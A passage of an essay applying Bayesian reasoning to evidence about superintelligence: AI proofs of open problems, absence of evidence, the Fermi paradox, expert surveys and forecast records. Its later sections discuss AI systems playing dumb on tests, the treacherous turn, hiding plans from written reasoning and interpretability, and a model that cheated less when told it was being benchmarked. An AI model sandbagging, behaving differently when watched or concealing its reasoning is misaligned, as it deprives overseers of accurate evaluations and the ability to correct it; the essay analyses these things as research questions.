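The charge is fair against anyone who used to cite the lack of such proofs as a reason to doubt superintelligence, because if their absence made it less probable, their arrival must make it more probable.

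But people sometimes have a good reason to change their minds about what counts as a sign of general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing else. Its win showed that a program could play chess that well without general intelligence, so people who called chess a poor test after 1997 were drawing on new evidence.

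Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss in this way, because Claude belongs to a family of general language models that also write software and answer questions about law and medicine, whereas Deep Blue's hardware and program were designed for one game. A sceptic who thinks the proof means less than people expected should be able to say what she has learned about how Claude found it. She should also give the proof some weight as evidence, unless she thinks it was equally likely whether or not superintelligence is near. If she thinks a different sign would be better evidence, she can name it now and say how confident she will be that superintelligence is near if it appears.

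### Whether the problems were easier than people thought

One reply to Häggström is that if AI solved a problem sooner than people expected, the problem may have been easier than they thought. This reasoning is sound, but limited. Full marks in an exam give a teacher some reason to think that the student is able and some reason to think that the exam was easy. If she then learns that the exam was easy, she should be less impressed by the student, because the easy exam explains at least part of the result.

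The reply is somewhat convincing for Navier–Stokes, because human mathematicians had already found a promising approach. It is less convincing for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to resolve for more than 160 years. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof massively, so a short one may exist, but no one had found it. The problem can therefore only be called easy for a system with Claude's particular strengths, which is close to saying that AI has become extremely good at this kind of work.

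Nate Soares, who works on the dangers of superintelligence, accepted that the Riemann hypothesis may have been easier than expected, but answered that if even that problem was, finding radically more efficient AI algorithms may be too. His answer is a good warning against assuming that the remaining obstacles are as hard as they look, but it is not evidence that any particular one is easy. Mathematicians' misjudgment of a problem in number theory is only weak evidence about whether r is above 1.

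### How large the likelihood ratio is

Almost everyone in this dispute can agree that the proofs are some evidence for superintelligence, but they disagree about how much. Suppose a person's credence that superintelligence will exist by 2050 was 20 per cent before the autumn, or odds of 1:4. If the likelihood ratio of the proofs is 6, her new odds are 6:4, a credence of 60 per cent, and she now expects superintelligence by 2050. If the ratio is 2, her new odds are 2:4, a credence of 33 per cent, and she still thinks it unlikely.

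The ratio depends mainly on how far success at tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks without them. A computer can check a formal proof or run a test on a piece of software. No program can check whether a business strategy is wise or a novel is good. Suppose that superintelligence requires machines to master checkable work first, and that wherever machines master it, proofs like these are equally likely to appear by 2026. The ratio then depends on the futures without superintelligence by 2050, and on the share of them in which machines master checkable work anyway and get stuck on the rest. The ratio is 1 divided by that share:

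| Share of futures without superintelligence in which machines still master checkable work | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One in six | 6 | 60 per cent |
| Half | 2 | 33 per cent |
| Nine in ten | 1.1 | 22 per cent |

There is good reason to think the share is large. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematical problems and reward it automatically for each correct answer. To judge a business strategy, they need the opinion of a person or another AI, which is slower, more expensive and often wrong. Present systems fit this pattern: they excel at mathematics, but METR found that they designed no useful new evaluations. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes, so we cannot infer from it how far the gains carry over to other tasks.

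However, not all mathematical research can be checked. A proof checker can confirm a finished argument, but it can't determine which unfinished ideas to pursue. Alpöge says that he chose the two ideas to combine and the setting in which to try them, and that Claude then made dozens of suggestions that left him in awe. For example, Claude proposed how long a chain of transformations the argument needed, which he expected would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Both he and Claude therefore supplied judgement, of a kind that may be useful well beyond mathematics.

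Yudkowsky and Häggström also don't need the skills to carry over directly. If AI research is checkable, machines that are good at checkable work could design better machines, and those might master the rest. Parts of AI research are checkable, since a computer can measure whether a new algorithm lowers the loss or runs faster. Better judgement is harder to measure, and most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 did not show up in the loss. The indirect route is a reason to put the share below what present systems alone would suggest. How far below depends on the returns to research, and estimates of those returns fall on both sides of the threshold.

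The ratio should not be applied again for each new theorem, because the results were not independent. Three independent results with a ratio of 6 each would multiply odds of 1:4 by 216 and give a credence of 98 per cent. But similar systems produced these results by similar methods, and Alpöge's own timeline of the Riemann proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Once a person knows that AI has mastered this kind of mathematics, another proof is nearly as likely if superintelligence is not coming as if it is. Progress on tasks that no computer can grade would tell her more. An example would be an AI system that designs evaluations METR's staff want to use.

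## What the absence of evidence shows

People who argue about superintelligence also appeal to what has not happened. Nobody has built a superintelligence in seventy years of AI research, astronomers have found no trace of one elsewhere, nobody has proved that one is impossible, and no agreed warning sign has appeared. Under Bayes' rule, failing to observe something can also count as evidence, but these four absences differ greatly in how much evidence they provide.

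### When silence counts

Failing to observe a sign counts against a claim exactly when the claim made the sign more probable. How much it counts depends on how likely people were to detect the sign if the claim was true. Suppose a person's credence in some claim is 30 per cent, and the sign appears 10 per cent of the time even when such a claim is false. If a true claim shows the sign 80 per cent of the time, silence has a probability of 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false. Her credence after silence is then:

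**(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.69, or about 9 per cent**

If a true claim shows the sign less often, the same silence counts for less:

| How often a true claim shows the sign | Credence after silence | Credence if the sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9% | 77% |
| 50% | 19% | 68% |
| 20% | 28% | 46% |
| 10% | 30% | 30% |

A sign and its absence can't both support the same claim. In every row but the bottom one, one result raises her credence and the other lowers it. In the bottom row, the sign is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, so neither result changes her credence.

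Yudkowsky's post *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007) illustrates the rule with a mistake by Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States. In February 1942 a questioner at a congressional hearing pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it suggested to him that they were waiting to strike together. But people with no plans for sabotage are less likely to commit any than people who are waiting to strike, so the absence of sabotage made a conspiracy less probable.

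Warren could have been right about a narrower claim, that the absence of sabotage made an organised group of saboteurs more likely. Suppose he gave a probability of 1/3 each to an organised group that would wait, to scattered saboteurs who would certainly have struck by then, and to no saboteurs at all. The absence of sabotage rules out the scattered saboteurs and raises the other two probabilities to 1/2 each. The probability that there are saboteurs of any kind still falls, from 2/3 to 1/2.

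Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to a dispute about glaciers in the 1890s. Henry Howorth suggested that Danish pirates had brought certain out-of-place boulders to England as anchors. He objected to the theory that a glacier had carried them because the ridge of debris that a glacier leaves where it stops was missing. Thomas Sheppard answered with the slogan, which he credited to the geologist Dugald Bell. Yet in 1897 Bell himself treated missing evidence as evidence of absence. He denied that the sea had once covered the land, on the grounds that it would have left traces "in innumerable localities".

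Bell's two positions are compatible because geologists could easily miss one ridge but could hardly miss every trace of a sea that covered a whole country. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this point in Bayesian terms, arguing that the slogan is strictly false but does little harm when people were unlikely to find evidence even if the thing existed. For example, palaeontologists knew of no coelacanth fossils later than the Cretaceous period and thought the fish was extinct until someone caught a live one near South Africa in 1938.

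Brewer thinks that missing evidence can matter even where evidence was unlikely to survive. For example, several kinds of rock that seem to form only when the Earth's plates move are missing from the geological record before about a billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern concludes that the modern kind of plate movement had not yet begun. Others reply that erosion destroyed the rocks. Stern answers that erosion would affect each kind differently, whereas their frequencies rise and fall together. Brewer argues that taking the missing evidence seriously makes both sides say what would have preserved or destroyed it, which they can then investigate. This is a good reason to study missing evidence, but not to lower a credence further than Sober's account allows. It also suggests that anyone who explains away a lack of evidence about superintelligence should give an explanation that other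 people can check.

### Seventy years of research

Seventy years without a superintelligence should lower a person's credence only if she hasn't already counted them. Davidson's forecasts already include them. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance for the next year is now 1/370, and counting the same seventy failures again would reduce it to 1/440. Under Laplace's rule, double counting would lower the chance more, from 1/72 to 1/142.

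A person who reached her credence another way, such as from the emulation argument, has not yet taken the failures into account. To do so, she has to ask how likely they were if her claim is true. If her claim is that superintelligence is technically possible, they were very likely. By the lower of Bostrom's estimates of the brain's speed, even the fastest computers were too slow until the 2000s, so researchers would probably have failed for the first fifty years anyway. Suppose she is 80 per cent confident that superintelligence is possible, and thinks that if it is, there was a 5 per cent chance that someone would have built one by now. The failures then lower her credence only to 79 per cent.

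Someone who had expected a 60 per cent chance of success by now should lower their estimate from 80 to 62 per cent. The long failure is therefore strong evidence against the early optimists' belief that a few decades of clever programming would produce human-level AI. It is much weaker evidence about what people could do with today's computers, which they have had for only a short time.

### The empty sky

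In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens were. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and more than 10 billion years old. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If technological civilisations are common, some should have had ample time to spread. Astronomers have found no sign of any, and this mismatch is called the Fermi paradox.

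Superintelligence makes the puzzle harder, because a machine far more capable than any human should find interstellar travel and large-scale engineering easier than we would. The lack of visible signs of other civilisations therefore seems to count against the claim that civilisations like ours usually build superintelligence. Suppose a person gives that claim a credence of 50 per cent. She thinks that if there was a civilisation within range with a long enough head start on us, we would have a 50 per cent chance of seeing its works if the claim is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. If she is sure there was such a civilisation, seeing nothing lowers her credence to 36 per cent. If she thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that there was one, her credence falls only to 48 per cent.

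We see no sign of superintelligences built by other civilisations, but other possible explanations make this weaker evidence that superintelligence is impossible or improbable. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, especially if evolution had to get past one very improbable step. Other civilisations may have died out early, or their machines may have had no reason to spread, or may use energy in ways that our telescopes cannot recognise. The popular explanation that civilisations build superintelligences that destroy them does not help much, because the machines would still be there and we would have to explain why we can't see them.

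A selection effect also limits what the absence of evidence shows. If a superintelligence took over every planet it reached, humans would not have evolved on a planet that one had reached long ago. We would therefore find none nearby, however common they were elsewhere. We could see distant ones if their light reached us before they did, but possibly not for long. A superintelligence spreading at half the speed of light from a billion light years away would arrive a billion years after its light, which would give observers on Earth plenty of time to notice it. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 10 million years after its light.

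If superintelligences spread that fast, almost everyone who looks up will see an empty sky, whether there are many superintelligences or none, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio is further from 1 if they spread slowly and conspicuously. The calculation also depends on whether people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist, as the self-indication assumption says, and philosophers disagree about that. Because these questions are unsettled, the empty sky is weak evidence about what will happen on Earth, and it doesn't help us judge whether superintelligence is more likely to arrive in 2035 or 2085.

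### No proof of impossibility

"Nobody has proved that superintelligence is impossible, so it must be possible" is an argument from ignorance, which treats the lack of a proof against a claim as support for it. Textbooks call this a fallacy, but the lack of a proof can be evidence if someone would probably have found one if the claim were false. Often, nobody would have found one even then. For example, Greek mathematicians looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a ruler and compass, and nobody proved this impossible until 1837. The lack of a proof during those two thousand years was almost no evidence that it could be done.

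Suppose a person's credence that superintelligence is possible is 80 per cent, and that if it were impossible, there would be a 5 per cent chance that someone would have proved it by now. The absence of such a proof raises her credence only to 81 per cent. The opposite argument, that superintelligence must be impossible because nobody has proved it possible, is also weak, because the only conclusive proof would be to build a superintelligence, and people might not have done so yet even if they could.

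A failed attempt at an impossibility proof is slightly more informative than no attempt. Van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove that human-level AI is out of reach of machine learning, but Guerzhoy found a gap in the proof that they could not easily repair. If able people keep trying and every attempt fails because of a gap like this, we should slowly become more confident that superintelligence is possible.

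Failure to find a proof that superintelligence is impossible may also be stronger evidence of its possibility in the next ten years than it was in the last ten. AI systems now settle many open problems in mathematics, so researchers are more likely to find a formal proof of impossibility if one exists. But the obstacle might be a fact about engineering instead of a theorem, in which case greater mathematical skill would not produce a proof.

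### The missing fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued against expecting clear warning when advanced AI is close. People who doubt that it is close sometimes say there will be such a warning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter*. The essay is about AGI, but its reasoning also applies to superintelligence.

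Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks fear of looking foolish held them back more than doubt about the fire did. A fire alarm removes that fear because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has too. It does this even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. He predicted that there would be signs of AGI, like the smoke, but none that everyone accepted until an AGI was actually running.

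Even the people closest to an invention can misjudge how far off it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Experts tend to judge by what they could do with their present tools, so a solution looks remote until they see how to reach it. There is also a selection effect among AI's achievements, because the impressive tasks that machines manage first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, such as chess. A critic can therefore always reply that the latest task was easier than it looked, and will often be right.

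Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel where most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. Another, also tentatively, suggested a score of 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50 to 60 per cent on these puzzles, and a few months later a program reached about 70. Neither prediction had failed when Yudkowsky wrote, but the hesitation suggested to him that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from a detailed understanding of how AI would progress.

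If Yudkowsky is right, the absence of an agreed alarm is about equally probable whether AGI is two years away or fifty. Its likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so it is no reason for comfort. Treating it as a sign that AGI is near would repeat Warren's mistake. The examples of Wright and Fermi may also be unrepresentative, because people remember them for being wrong. Yudkowsky acknowledges that others said "fifty years" and were right. His argument that nobody can time such inventions well therefore counts as much against confident predictions that AGI will come soon as against confident predictions that it won't.

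After the events of 2026, the essay looks mostly right about disagreement. In its scenario, sceptics close to the end would still be pointing out that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a sensible conversation. AI has since done both, but people still disagree. Aaronson and Frank drew nearly opposite conclusions from AI's successes in mathematics. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive.

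The essay seems less accurate in its prediction that, until the end, people would fear looking foolish if they talked about AGI as imminent. The RAND report treats forecasts of AGI within one to four years as credible, and notes that some come from the leaders of AI companies. But Yudkowsky had allowed that such talk might become respectable very shortly before the end, so whether the report counts against his prediction depends on when AGI arrives.

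Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose their own warning signs in advance, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks without help, or AI systems doing more than half of AI research. People who had agreed on a warning sign would have less room to explain it away, and its absence would also be evidence. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2032. She expects the sign to appear by 2029 with a probability of 80 per cent if AGI is coming by 2032, and 10 per cent if it is not. If the sign has not appeared by 2029, she should lower her estimate from 30 per cent to about 9 per cent. The software sign suits this purpose better, because people could still argue for years about how to measure half of AI research.

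### Danaher on machines that hide

An AI system might conceal things on purpose, unlike old rocks or distant galaxies. Because of this possibility, *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), by the legal scholar Danaher, compares Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a defence of belief in God.

The defence is a response to the problem of evil. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe imagined a deer suffering unseen in a forest fire. He argued that its suffering seems to serve no purpose, so it probably serves none, and that this counts against God's existence. Sceptical theists reject the step from "seems" to "probably". They say that humans know only some of the possible goods and have no reason to think these are typical of the rest.

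Danaher finds the same reasoning in Bostrom's reply to people who would test an AI system in a closed environment and release it only after it had repeatedly behaved well. Bostrom objected that a system with hostile aims might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, which he called the treacherous turn. It might also fail hard tests on purpose to hide its abilities. Danaher calls this playing dumb, and it matters most for the question of whether superintelligence exists or is near, because a poor test result no longer shows that a machine lacks an ability if the machine can play dumb.

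Critics say that sceptical theism leads to moral paralysis. Someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree would have to wonder whether the child's suffering served some greater good that a rescue would prevent. Danaher argues that the treacherous turn could likewise make people suspicious of every AI system, including those that already exist. For all anyone knew in 2015, Google's self-driving car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was a superintelligence waiting for its moment. He draws two opposite conclusions:

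- **The reductio.** An idea that commits people to absurd beliefs needs to be dropped or revised, and the treacherous turn does this. It amounts to David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow, applied only to AI. People rightly ignore Hume's doubt in daily life, so engineers should keep relying on careful tests. Danaher says that the debate has an "absurdly low modal standard", meaning that a scenario needs only to be possible to carry great weight.
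- **The a fortiori.** If Bostrom is right that a superintelligence could plan in ways we can't foresee, he should be far more worried than he is. People should stop all AI research and hope that no existing system has already crossed the threshold. Even apparent benefits would be no comfort, since they might be part of a longer plan.

Danaher doesn't choose between them, though he notes a difference that favours the a fortiori argument. Believers think that God created everything, so they can treat the whole world as evidence of God's intentions. Testers observe an AI system only in an artificial setting, so they have less evidence of its intentions.

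### What a machine needs in order to hide

The arithmetic of Warren's case supports a position between Danaher's two conclusions. Suppose that before testing a new model, someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it has some ability and will show it, a 5 per cent chance that it has the ability and will hide it, and a 75 per cent chance that it lacks the ability. The tests reveal the ability nine times out of ten if the model has it and isn't hiding it, and never if the model is hiding it. If the tests find nothing, the three possibilities have relative weights of 2, 5 and 75, so their credence that the model has the ability falls from 25 per cent to 7/82, or about 8.5 per cent.

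The tests are therefore worth running, contrary to the a fortiori argument. But repeating them could never bring her credence below about 6 per cent, because they can't detect a model that hides. The reductio leaves out this limit. Danaher's engineers would be right to learn something from a good record, but a longer record of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter.

To lower her credence below 6 per cent, she has to look for the abilities that hiding requires. A model that hides an ability must recognise a test, work out what the testers want to measure, and fail convincingly. It must also keep the plan out of its written reasoning and out of any internal activity that researchers can interpret. Suppose a search would find these abilities in 80 per cent of models that have the original ability, whether or not they hide it, and would wrongly report them in 10 per cent of other models. If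 the search also finds nothing, her credence falls from 8.5 to 2 per cent.

Bostrom answers that a clever enough machine would conceal these abilities too. That is possible, but the machine would have to be good at concealment before anyone first looked for it. If models improve gradually, they should make clumsy attempts before skilful ones, and testers would have a chance of catching the clumsy ones. Even Bostrom allows for a brief moment before a machine realises that it needs to deceive. A machine that skipped the clumsy stage would escape every test, but the lack of any sign of it would not be evidence that it exists, since people would see the same thing if there were no such machine. Anyone who believes in such a machine needs some other reason, and the more perfect its concealment has to be, the less likely the machine is to begin with.

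Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently under different conditions, by changing what they tell it or comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. A sceptical theist cannot do this with God. A model can pretend that it cannot prove a theorem, but it cannot fake a correct proof. The possibility that a model is hiding its abilities therefore makes its failures weaker evidence without affecting the evidence from its successes.

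### Models that suspect a test

AI models can already often recognise a test, which is one of the abilities that hiding requires. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often say that they are in a test, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. To the extent that suspecting a test makes a badly behaved model act like a good one, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that a model is good. Monitoring models at work is also becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The absence of an alarm is therefore weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

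The pseudonymous blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes whether a model recognises a test from whether recognising it changes the model's behaviour. A model could recognise every test and still behave as it otherwise would, in which case the tests would be just as informative. Anthropic measures awareness, but cheema complains that the company's latest report gives little or no estimate of how awareness affects the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

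Two experiments from November 2026 point to different answers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when peralice added a line to the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

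The figures still show that a clean record can be much weaker evidence, though not worthless, when a model detects that it is being tested. Suppose that the runs are independent and that testers want to tell a model like Fable 5.2 from one that never cheats. If a model like Fable 5.2 does not detect the test, it has a probability of 0.66¹⁰, or about 1 in 64, of getting through ten runs without cheating, so ten clean runs are strong evidence against that kind of model. If it does detect the test, the probability is 0.93¹⁰, or almost 1 in 2, and the testers would need about 57 clean runs for equally strong evidence.

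Hsu and Arnesen got a different result at OpenAI when they compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially improved its results if the information was right and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real use were the ones that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test.

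A test can therefore mislead even when the machine isn't deceiving anyone, and it can make a model look better or worse than it is. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so both results may be right. Together they weaken Danaher's reductio, because a model that behaves differently under test is no longer hypothetical. They give less support to the a fortiori argument, because researchers can allow for a difference they can measure.

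## How much expert opinion and forecasts count

Few people can test a new AI model themselves or judge whether AI research will keep speeding up, so most have to go by what experts say. An expert's opinion is indirect evidence, and how much it counts depends on how she formed it and why she gives it.

### When an opinion is evidence

People are right to trust weather forecasters about tomorrow's rain. Forecasters understand the atmosphere, find out every day whether they were right, and earn the same whether it rains or not. A car dealer who says that a car will last twenty years may know a lot about cars, but he has a reason to say so even if it isn't true, and he will rarely find out whether he was right.

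Agreement among experts counts for more if they reached their views independently. Researchers who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors in a thousand estimates have a correlation of 0.2, the average of those estimates is only about as reliable as the average of five independent ones.

Nobody has had feedback on predictions of superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues note that even AGI forecasters have no resolved forecasts to check their judgement against. Forecasters can check it on smaller questions, such as when AI will reach a given score on a test, but people who do well on those may not do well at predicting superintelligence.

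It is also unclear which field's experts to consult. Machine learning researchers know what present methods can do. Neuroscientists can better judge how much of a brain an emulation would have to copy, and economists can better judge whether investment will keep growing. Professional forecasters are good at weighing evidence, but usually on questions that resolve within a year or so.

Fisher and Severini argue that experts disagree about the future of AI mainly because they hold different beliefs about how technology develops over long periods, and that knowing how a neural network works doesn't settle which of these beliefs is right. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributes his worry about AI partly to being "mildly depressed". They would count more kinds of people as experts. Their argument is convincing for forecasts about 2100 but less so for forecasts about next year,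 because someone who has used an unreleased model knows things relevant to those that a historian of technology does not.

Most people who have used unreleased models work for the companies that sell them. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, whose company NVIDIA makes AI chips, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Having a stake in the answer doesn't make anyone wrong, but it makes their statements weaker evidence, and this also applies to critics with a book or a reputation to defend.

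### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked about superintelligence directly. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, of whom 170 (31 per cent) replied. Two of the four groups invited had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, the third was a Greek association of AI researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most cited authors in AI. The survey also asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075.

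They then asked how likely such machines were to lead, within two years and within thirty, to machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were 10 per cent and 75 per cent. The thirty-year median was 90 per cent among people who had attended conferences on general AI, but 50 per cent among the most cited authors. Of the conference-goers, 65 per cent replied, compared with 29 per cent of the most cited authors. An overall median therefore depends heavily on whom the organisers invite and who replies.

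The largest survey avoids some of these problems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Only about 15 per cent of those contacted took part, though most groups responded at similar rates.

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The combined forecasts gave an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart. The respondents asked about occupations first had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have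 made them think of jobs that are hard to automate.

The format of the question also made a large difference. Researchers asked for the year by which "every task" would have a 50 per cent chance put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for particular years gave answers that implied 34 years. The method of combining answers matters too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for an even chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because a few people gave very late dates.

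Grace and colleagues also asked about AI vastly better than humans at all professions, which is close to superintelligence. The median answers were a 10 per cent chance of such AI within two years of machines being able to do every task, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. Multiplying that 60 per cent by the 50 per cent chance that machines can do every task by 2047 gives a rough minimum of 30 per cent for superintelligence by 2077. If we start from the question about occupations instead, the date for the same 30 per cent is 2146.

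The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and forecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's newest AGI forecast, made in April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

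The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave an even chance that it will happen by 2050. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records on geopolitical questions, also gave 80 per cent and, on the same assumption, an even chance by 2047. Without the assumption, the experts' answers imply about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which puts their even chance between those years.

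| Survey | Who answered | What machines can do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 774 AI researchers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
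| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | LEAP's experts | Nearly all desk work, better than most professionals | 2050, if it happens this century |

Organisers can also misreport what they asked. In 2025 LEAP's members estimated what share of the panel would describe progress up to 2030 as "rapid". The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, presented as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the two are different. A member who was certain that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would see no chance of it being the majority view. The institute then corrected the wording.

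### Forecasts that came too early

Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and other forecasts have also been too early. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They found that people tended to put it 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were writing, and that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. If forecasters always say "in about 25 years", their saying so now is almost no evidence that it will arrive then.

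Several recent surveys fit this pattern uncomfortably well. Müller and Bostrom's respondents put the even-chance date about 27 years away, and both LEAP's experts and the researchers asked in 2023 about AI doing every task put it about 24 years away. But AI researchers put it 45 years away in 2016 and 38 in 2022, so the pattern doesn't always hold. The milestones that respondents are asked about have also become harder, from matching a typical human to beating most professionals.

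Chalmers was more cautious than Good. In 2010 he thought human-level AI by 2100 was somewhat more likely than not, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Nobody can score the three-decade forecast until 2040, though it looks less likely to be right than it did in 2010.

Bold predictions by famous people have often missed their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five such predictions by September 2026 and counted one success, a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site names no author and picks the most publicised predictions, so its 20 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how accurate careful forecasters are.

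*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75 per cent. At 75 per cent, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.

### Forecasts that came too late

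Over the past two years, most forecasters have made the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own:

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 per cent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
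| Length of software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

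Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that anyone who had read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. This helps explain the Ledger's results, because a prediction can miss its deadline and still be closer than the sceptics' predictions.

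The misses in the table are less independent than they look. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says his early forecasts were too slow partly because he gave a lot of weight to progress returning to its old pace. Other forecasters who expected a slowdown would have been wrong about several rows for the same reason. Most of the rows also concern mathematics, programming or sales. GDP and employment depend on a much wider range of abilities, and Todd acknowledges that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on them by now.

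The announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised forecasters even after a year of such results. Häggström reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 as the date for a proof only about a month before Alpöge announced one. Days before the announcement, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035. In July it had still been in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. A central estimate of 2035 is also compatible with a few per cent chance of a proof in 2026, so one early proof is only moderate evidence against the reliability of the forecasters who gave that estimate.

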